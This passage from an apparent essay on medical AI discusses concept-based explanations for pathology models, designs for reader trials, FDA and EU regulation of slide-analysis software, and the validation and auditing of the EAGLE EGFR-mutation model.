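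This result is promising, but it is probably due mostly to the tiles. The list contained every term the model could use, and the pathologists didn't see how much each one had contributed to the prediction. The study also had no group that saw the prediction alone. It doesn't report how often the pathologists doubted the 16 correct predictions, which matters because someone who doubted every prediction would also catch every error.

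No published reader study in pathology appears to have compared heatmaps, named concepts and no explanation. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a 2026 evaluation of a prostate biopsy system, compared the system with unaided pathologists but did not test pathologists using it. The paper describes automation bias in pathology as a risk that has not been fully characterized.

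### What a pathologist can check, and what the check proves

The case for named concepts is that a pathologist can dispute them. *Translating Features to Findings*, a review of melanoma diagnosis, argues that a model that first predicts histologic features gives pathologists reasoning they can check or dispute. If the model lists "cribriform glands" and the marked tile contains none, the pathologist has a specific reason to reject the model's grade. A heatmap over the same tile doesn't name a feature to check. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (Schirris, Marcus and colleagues, 2025) goes further with a slide viewer that lets users test an explanation by running the model on different parts of the tissue.

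A named concept could be especially helpful when a model relies on an artifact. The label "tissue fold" next to a cancer prediction would be an obvious warning, if the dictionary has a feature for folds and that feature is named correctly. Neither is guaranteed, and SCOPE's tissue-only vocabulary has no terms for such artifacts.

A list of concepts can also mislead because the concepts may describe the tissue accurately but have no bearing on the model's prediction. Suppose a model classifies a normal lymph node as metastatic because of a fold in the tissue, but the explanation lists "crowded dark nuclei". The pathologist finds crowded dark nuclei, which are present in any lymph node, and takes them as evidence that the prediction is correct.

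A pathologist should weigh a confirmed concept by how often it occurs with each diagnosis. If crowded dark nuclei appear in 90% of tumor tiles and 80% of normal ones, finding them multiplies the odds of tumor by 0.90/0.80, or 1.125, which raises a 50% probability to only 53%. A pattern that appears in 30% of tumor tiles and 1% of normal ones would raise the probability from 50% to 97%. But if the pathologist had already noticed the pattern before seeing the list, confirming it adds no new evidence.

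A vocabulary full of related terms makes it easy to produce a plausible list. In the kidney test by Lazard and colleagues, plain similarity linked 63 of the 200 patterns to more than 100 terms each. The encoder in the 20-slide study matched fat cells to "fibrous tissue" until a pathologist helped filter out such terms. Fat is easy to recognize, but a pathologist in a hurry may not question a wrong term that sounds reasonable for the tissue.

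Telling doctors to be careful may not be enough to keep them from over-relying on AI. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites research in which AI-literacy training didn't eliminate automation bias. It also describes designs that reduced over-reliance by forcing users to think before accepting advice, but made the system harder to use.

### A trial that could settle the question

No one appears to have published a reader trial of sparse concepts in diagnosis. Such a trial could randomly assign pathologists to four groups that all see the same slides and predictions. The first group would see no explanation, the second a heatmap, and the third the concepts that contributed most, each with example tiles. The fourth group would see concepts with their contributions shuffled. Qin and colleagues already keep the ten most strongly activating tiles for each concept, which would work as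 the example tiles.

The shuffled group would show whether an explanation's content matters or only its presence. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used this idea in ten cases, giving clinicians explanations with randomly recombined features and contributions without telling them. If pathologists caught as many errors with shuffled concepts as with real ones, the real concepts would only be making them examine the slides for longer.

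The trial would also need enough wrong predictions, which could be planted. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that did this. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

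A trial of explanations needs errors from a real model, because an invented suggestion has no computation behind it to explain. Some errors could be the model's ordinary mistakes, and others could come from a model trained to rely on a shortcut, like the fold classifier in the PICASSO experiment, so that a correct explanation would expose the fault. Analyzing the two kinds separately would show whether concepts help only when the model's reason is absurd. The planted errors should also be rarer than 30%, because a rate that high would make readers more suspicious than they would be in practice.

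The main outcome would be the share of wrong predictions that pathologists reject in favor of the correct diagnosis. The study would also have to report the share of correct predictions they reject, because an explanation that raised both shares from 10% to 30% would only make pathologists more skeptical, without helping them tell right predictions from wrong ones. A separate group reading the slides without AI would show which mistakes the AI caused.

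Such a trial would have to be larger than the existing pathology studies. To detect an increase in rejected errors from 60% to 75%, with 80% power and a 5% significance level, each group needs about 149 decisions on wrong predictions. Decisions by the same pathologist resemble each other, which increases the number. With 12 wrong predictions per reader and a correlation of 0.1 between one reader's decisions, the requirement is multiplied by

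$$1+(12-1)\times 0.1=2.1$$

to about 313 decisions, or 27 pathologists per group and 108 in all. That doesn't include the unaided group or a correction for comparing several explanations, and a 15-point improvement is an optimistic assumption.

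## What regulators require and what a concept test can add

No regulator appears to have asked for a test that removes or changes concepts in a pathology model, or to have publicly accepted one as evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized pathology software based on its measured performance. European law also requires that users can interpret an AI system's output, but it doesn't specify how. Companies may have submitted concept tests in confidential applications, and these tests wouldn't necessarily appear in the public summaries.

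### Paige Prostate: a mark that a pathologist can check

In September 2021, the FDA authorized Paige Prostate, which helps pathologists find cancer in prostate biopsies. The pathologist first reads the slide alone. If the software classifies the slide as suspicious, it then marks the one point where cancer is most likely. The FDA order allows it only as an aid, so its output can't serve as the primary diagnosis.

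The FDA's decision summary, republished by the consulting firm Innolitics as *Paige Prostate*, describes two main studies. In the first, the software ran alone on 728 slides and had a sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 94.0%. A cancer slide counted as detected only if the point the software marked fell within a set distance of tumor that pathologists had outlined. In eight of the 17 misses, the software correctly called the slide suspicious but marked the wrong place. This location requirement is as close as the FDA came to checking whether a prediction was right for the right reason, but the mark, like a heatmap, gives only a location.

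In the other study, 16 pathologists read 527 slides, first without the software and then with it. Their average sensitivity rose from 89.5% to 96.8%, and specificity hardly changed. When pathologists changed a wrong "no cancer" reading, they switched to "defer for more information" about four times in five, and the study counted that as positive. The FDA expected the benefit per patient to be substantially smaller, because a patient usually has many biopsy cores and cancer often appears in several of them.

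The software also raised 25 false alarms in the first study, 19 of them on slides from outside hospitals. The summary attributes the false alarms to pen marks, blur from uneven tissue thickness, and other artifacts. A concept test could have checked the role of pen marks by removing the pen-mark features from those slides and seeing whether the calls changed. The reader study excluded slides with blur, folds or artifacts bad enough to hinder interpretation, so it offers little evidence on whether pathologists would reject such false alarms.

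The FDA then created a category for similar products. Its rules, in eCFR's *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology*, require a description of the algorithm and its training data, tests on several scanners, and a study of users reading slides with and without the device. They also require tests of outputs such as heatmaps, but the example they give is a test of whether the device locates the right regions. The misleading attention maps from HIPPO's blue-square experiment could have passed such a test because they highlighted tumor.

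### ArteraAI Prostate: a risk that nobody can see on the slide

ArteraAI Prostate, which the FDA authorized on July 31, 2025, estimates a patient's ten-year risk of metastasis and of death from prostate cancer. According to the FDA's decision summary, republished by Innolitics, the software uses image features learned without labels, much as foundation models do. The doctor receives a risk category for each outcome and, for low- and intermediate-risk patients, a percentage risk of metastasis. None of the outputs listed in the summary identifies the tissue that led to the score.

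The validation study covered 886 patients at three US sites. The ten-year risk of metastasis was 28.1% in the high-risk category and 3.3% in the low-risk category. Among the 72 African American patients, the risk in the low-risk category was 9.0%, compared with 2.9% for everyone else in that category. The 9.0% figure is based on two metastases in 36 patients and has a 95% interval of 1.3% to 26.3%, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A concept test might show that the model responds to something that differs between the groups, but only more patients and longer follow-up could establish the true risk.

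In its classification order, FDA (2025) names two dangers: a wrong or missing result, and a user misinterpreting a result. For both, it requires performance studies and labeling, including a description of when the device may fail. It doesn't require the maker to show which tissue patterns drive the score or to run a reader study. That seems backwards, because nobody can check a ten-year risk by looking at a slide, whereas a pathologist can check for cancer at the point Paige Prostate marks.

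The order also includes a predetermined change control plan, which lets the maker add other FDA-cleared scanners after passing tests agreed in advance. The plan covers the upload software and image-file conversion, while the algorithm stays locked.

*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA's general guidance on such plans, is final, and the National Law Review dates the current version to August 18, 2025. The FDA's broader guidance on designing, documenting and maintaining AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), was still a draft in July 2026 and was labeled "not for implementation". In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts issued joint principles on transparency. These recommend telling users about a device's logic when that information is available, so the recommendation does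 not cover models whose logic nobody can state.

### European duties and dates

In the European Union, slide software that helps diagnose cancer falls under the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation and generally needs assessment by an independent body before sale. The maker has to provide evidence of scientific validity (a link between what the test measures and the patient's condition), analytical performance and clinical performance. A concept study could support scientific validity by identifying the tissue patterns that connect a slide to a mutation, although the regulation doesn't require one.

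The EU's AI Act classifies AI devices that need this independent assessment as high-risk. Article 13 requires them to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the device's accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, give information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the device can interpret its output, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias and override the device.

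A list of concepts could help a maker meet both duties, but a marked region or a confidence score might help too. Neither article requires proof that an explanation matches the model's computation. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions, but only for a separate list of uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, which doesn't normally include diagnostic devices.

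The 2026 Digital Omnibus postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the separate list of uses and to **August 2, 2028** for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The later date applies to slide software because medical and in vitro diagnostic devices belong to the second group. The device regulations already apply.

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a revision of the device rules that would move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act's list of products. If it becomes law, the high-risk duties would no longer apply to these devices directly, and the Commission would have to impose those duties through the device rules instead.

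### A silent trial of an EGFR model

Predicting EGFR mutations in lung cancer shows what a concept test could add to performance data. The evidence on accuracy for this task is unusually good. In *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025) created EAGLE by adapting Prov-GigaPath to the task with 5,174 slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York.

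The hospital normally runs a rapid genetic test first, which takes about two days and uses up tissue that full sequencing may need. Sequencing takes about 18 days. With EAGLE, samples with very low scores would count as negative and those with very high scores as positive, without the rapid test. Samples in between would still get it. Sequencing would need to confirm a positive result before treatment, because different EGFR mutations call for different drugs.

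In a silent trial, a model runs on new patients' samples as they arrive, but its output doesn't affect their care. EAGLE's silent trial ran from May to August 2024 and covered 197 samples from primary lung tumors. EAGLE had an AUC of 0.890, with sequencing as the reference, and its results were ready in a median of 44 minutes. Before the trial, the researchers had set three pairs of cutoffs using earlier patients. In the table, negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct, and positive predictive value is the same for positive results.

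| Workflow | Negative predictive value | Positive predictive value | Rapid tests avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid test alone, 1,685 earlier patients | 0.954 | 0.988 | – |
| EAGLE, cutoffs 0.004 and 0.999 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 18% |
| EAGLE, cutoffs 0.023 and 0.997 | 0.970 | 0.984 | 37% |
| EAGLE, cutoffs 0.038 and 0.995 | 0.963 | 0.984 | 43% |

These are good results, but the values for EAGLE describe the whole workflow, including the samples that still got the rapid test. A hospital deciding whether to skip the rapid test needs EAGLE's own negative predictive value, which could be lower or higher. Suppose the workflow calls 136 samples negative and five of them have the mutation, which gives a negative predictive value of 0.963. If EAGLE alone called 60 of the 136 negative and all five errors were among them, its own value would be 55/60, or 0.917. If all five errors came from the rapid test,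 EAGLE's value would be 1.

The sample is also small. The 95% interval around 0.963 runs from 0.930 to 0.992, so the workflow could be somewhat worse than the rapid test alone.

The trial's main analysis left out metastases because EAGLE had done worse on them. In the earlier validation at the same hospital, the AUC was 0.90 for primary tumors and 0.75 for metastases. Across outside institutions, the AUC was 0.870 on 1,484 scans. Many slides are counted more than once in that total because Mount Sinai scanned most of its 294 slides on three machines.

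### What accuracy data can't settle

An assurance argument consists of a specific safety claim, the evidence for it, and the assumptions needed to get from the evidence to the claim. For EAGLE, the claim might be that a particular hospital can skip the rapid test for primary tumors that score below 0.038 without missing more mutations than it does now. The silent trial supports this claim for one hospital over four months. Another hospital using EAGLE would be assuming that it works as well on different patients, scanners and slide preparations.

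*Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction* (Rakaee, Nassar and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption independently. EAGLE had an AUC of 0.83 in 1,759 patients at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston and 0.81 in 339 patients in a European study. But its AUC fell to 0.68 in Asian patients (95% interval 0.55 to 0.78) and to 0.66 in samples from the pleura, the lining of the lung. Asian patients had the highest rate of EGFR mutations, so the model did badly in a group that especially needs the result. Matching the mutation rates of Asian and European patients did not remove the gap (0.67 compared with 0.83).

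Ordinary performance testing found this weakness without any explanation of the model, but it couldn't identify the cause. Rakaee and colleagues suggest that tissue from these patients may differ in ways the training data didn't capture.

The cutoffs also performed differently. For the Boston patients, Rakaee and colleagues used 0.03 and 0.95, which avoided up to 57% of rapid tests with a sensitivity of 0.84, so about 69 of the group's 432 mutations would go undetected. The rapid test alone had a sensitivity of 0.918 in New York, although in different patients. Using two cutoffs may therefore work at another hospital, but that hospital can't assume that the New York cutoffs or error rates will apply.

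### Checking for artifacts near the cutoffs

Campanella and colleagues checked whether artifacts affected the AUC on the TCGA slides. It stayed stable when they excluded all the slides with a given type of artifact, and rose from 0.860 to 0.918 when they excluded those with the most severe artifacts. So artifacts didn't inflate the average accuracy much, and the worst ones lowered it.

This check can miss an artifact that changes what happens to a patient. Suppose a tissue fold lowers the logit by 0.5, whether or not the tumor has a mutation. A clean slide with a logit of −3.0 has a score of 0.047, which is above the 0.038 cutoff, so the sample gets the rapid test. With a fold, the logit is −3.5 and the score is 0.029, so the sample does not get the test. If folds are rare, the AUC hardly changes.

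A silent trial is also too small to find rare problems. If an artifact such as a tissue fold occurs on 1% of slides, a trial of 197 samples would include only about two cases. A concept audit could test the artifact's effect on every slide by adding fold features or real folded tiles, then counting how many more samples cross a cutoff than when a matched control is added.

The same approach could explain some of EAGLE's errors. Campanella and colleagues found that some EGFR-mutated tumors with scores below 0.5 had many lymphocytes. Pao and colleagues had seen a similar tendency in their own EGFR model when hobnail cells occurred with inflammation. If removing the lymphocyte features raised the scores of such tumors, a laboratory could send every lymphocyte-rich sample to the rapid test regardless of its score. PICASSO's hobnail features would also be worth testing this way.

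Nobody appears to have published a concept audit of EAGLE. Its code and weights are public, so an outside group could do one. The audit would need a new dictionary, because fine-tuning changed Prov-GigaPath's embeddings and a dictionary learned from the original encoder might no longer fit them.

### After an update and at a new hospital

The same difficulty arises when a model is updated. If the old and new versions each miss five of 65 mutations, their sensitivity is identical, but the new version could miss five different patients, perhaps because it relies on different tissue. Running both versions on the same slides would show which predictions changed, and a concept audit might explain why.

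Comparing the two versions feature by feature is unreliable, though, because each would have its own dictionary. Defining the concept outside the model would be safer, for example with tiles in which pathologists have marked hobnail cells. HIPPO's method of removing or adding real tiles is useful here because it works with any encoder. A change control plan could limit how many predictions may change when a given artifact appears. The ArteraAI plan doesn't need this limit for retraining, because its algorithm stays locked, but a new scanner can change the embeddings even if the model stays the same.

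At a new hospital, software could track how often each concept appears and raise an alarm before any sequencing results arrive. Suppose folds appear on 5% of slides in the validation data. Among the first 200 slides at the new hospital, one would expect 10, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{200\times0.05\times0.95}\approx3.1$$

so 24 folded slides would be about 4.5 standard deviations too many. Tracking a thousand concepts this way, with an alarm at three standard deviations, would produce about three false alarms by chance alone. Earlier ablations could help here, since a surge in a concept that barely affects predictions is less urgent than one in a concept that moves samples across a cutoff.

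Frequencies can't reveal every problem. A new artifact may have no feature in the dictionary, although it might cause an unusual rise in the residual. A more serious problem is that the link between a tissue pattern and the mutation can differ between groups of patients. If hobnail cells were equally common in Asian and European patients but predicted the mutation less well in Asian patients, every frequency would look normal while the AUC fell. Detecting that drop would require genetic results from those patients.

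### Is validated performance enough?

People who think so can point to drugs that doctors prescribed for decades before anyone understood their mechanisms, because trials had shown that they worked. On this view, explanations may even distract from better evidence. The FDA's decisions fit this position, as does the work of Rakaee and colleagues, who found EAGLE's weakest groups by measuring accuracy in each.

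The opposing view is that someone should be able to inspect the reasoning behind a high-stakes prediction, because no trial covers every patient, scanner and artifact that will arise in use. A drug is also chemically the same at every hospital, while a slide model's input changes with the local stain and scanner, so a shortcut that worked at one hospital may fail at the next. But the available methods can't yet provide complete reasoning, because they leave residuals and their dictionaries are unstable.

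A concept audit matters more when errors take longer to come to light. When every sample still goes to sequencing, as in New York, a laboratory learns within about three weeks which of EAGLE's calls were wrong. It can monitor accuracy directly, so a concept audit is helpful but not essential. With ArteraAI Prostate, the outcome may take ten years to appear, so a shift in the concepts behind its scores could be one of the few early warnings.

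The hardest case would be a hospital with no sequencing. Bertolaccini, Chiari and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, warn that a slide-based prediction can look accurate and still be unsafe as a replacement for sequencing. Campanella and colleagues propose EAGLE only as a screening test, but they hope such models will reach regions with little access to testing. A hospital there might never find out which of its negative results were wrong. Before relying on the model, it would need to have a sample of its own patients sequenced elsewhere, including enough from each group in which EAGLE has done badly. A concept audit could help choose which slides to send, but it couldn't replace the genetic results. Neither the audit nor the sequencing would show whether using EAGLE improved patients' outcomes, which Campanella and colleagues say requires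 a trial in which its predictions guide care.
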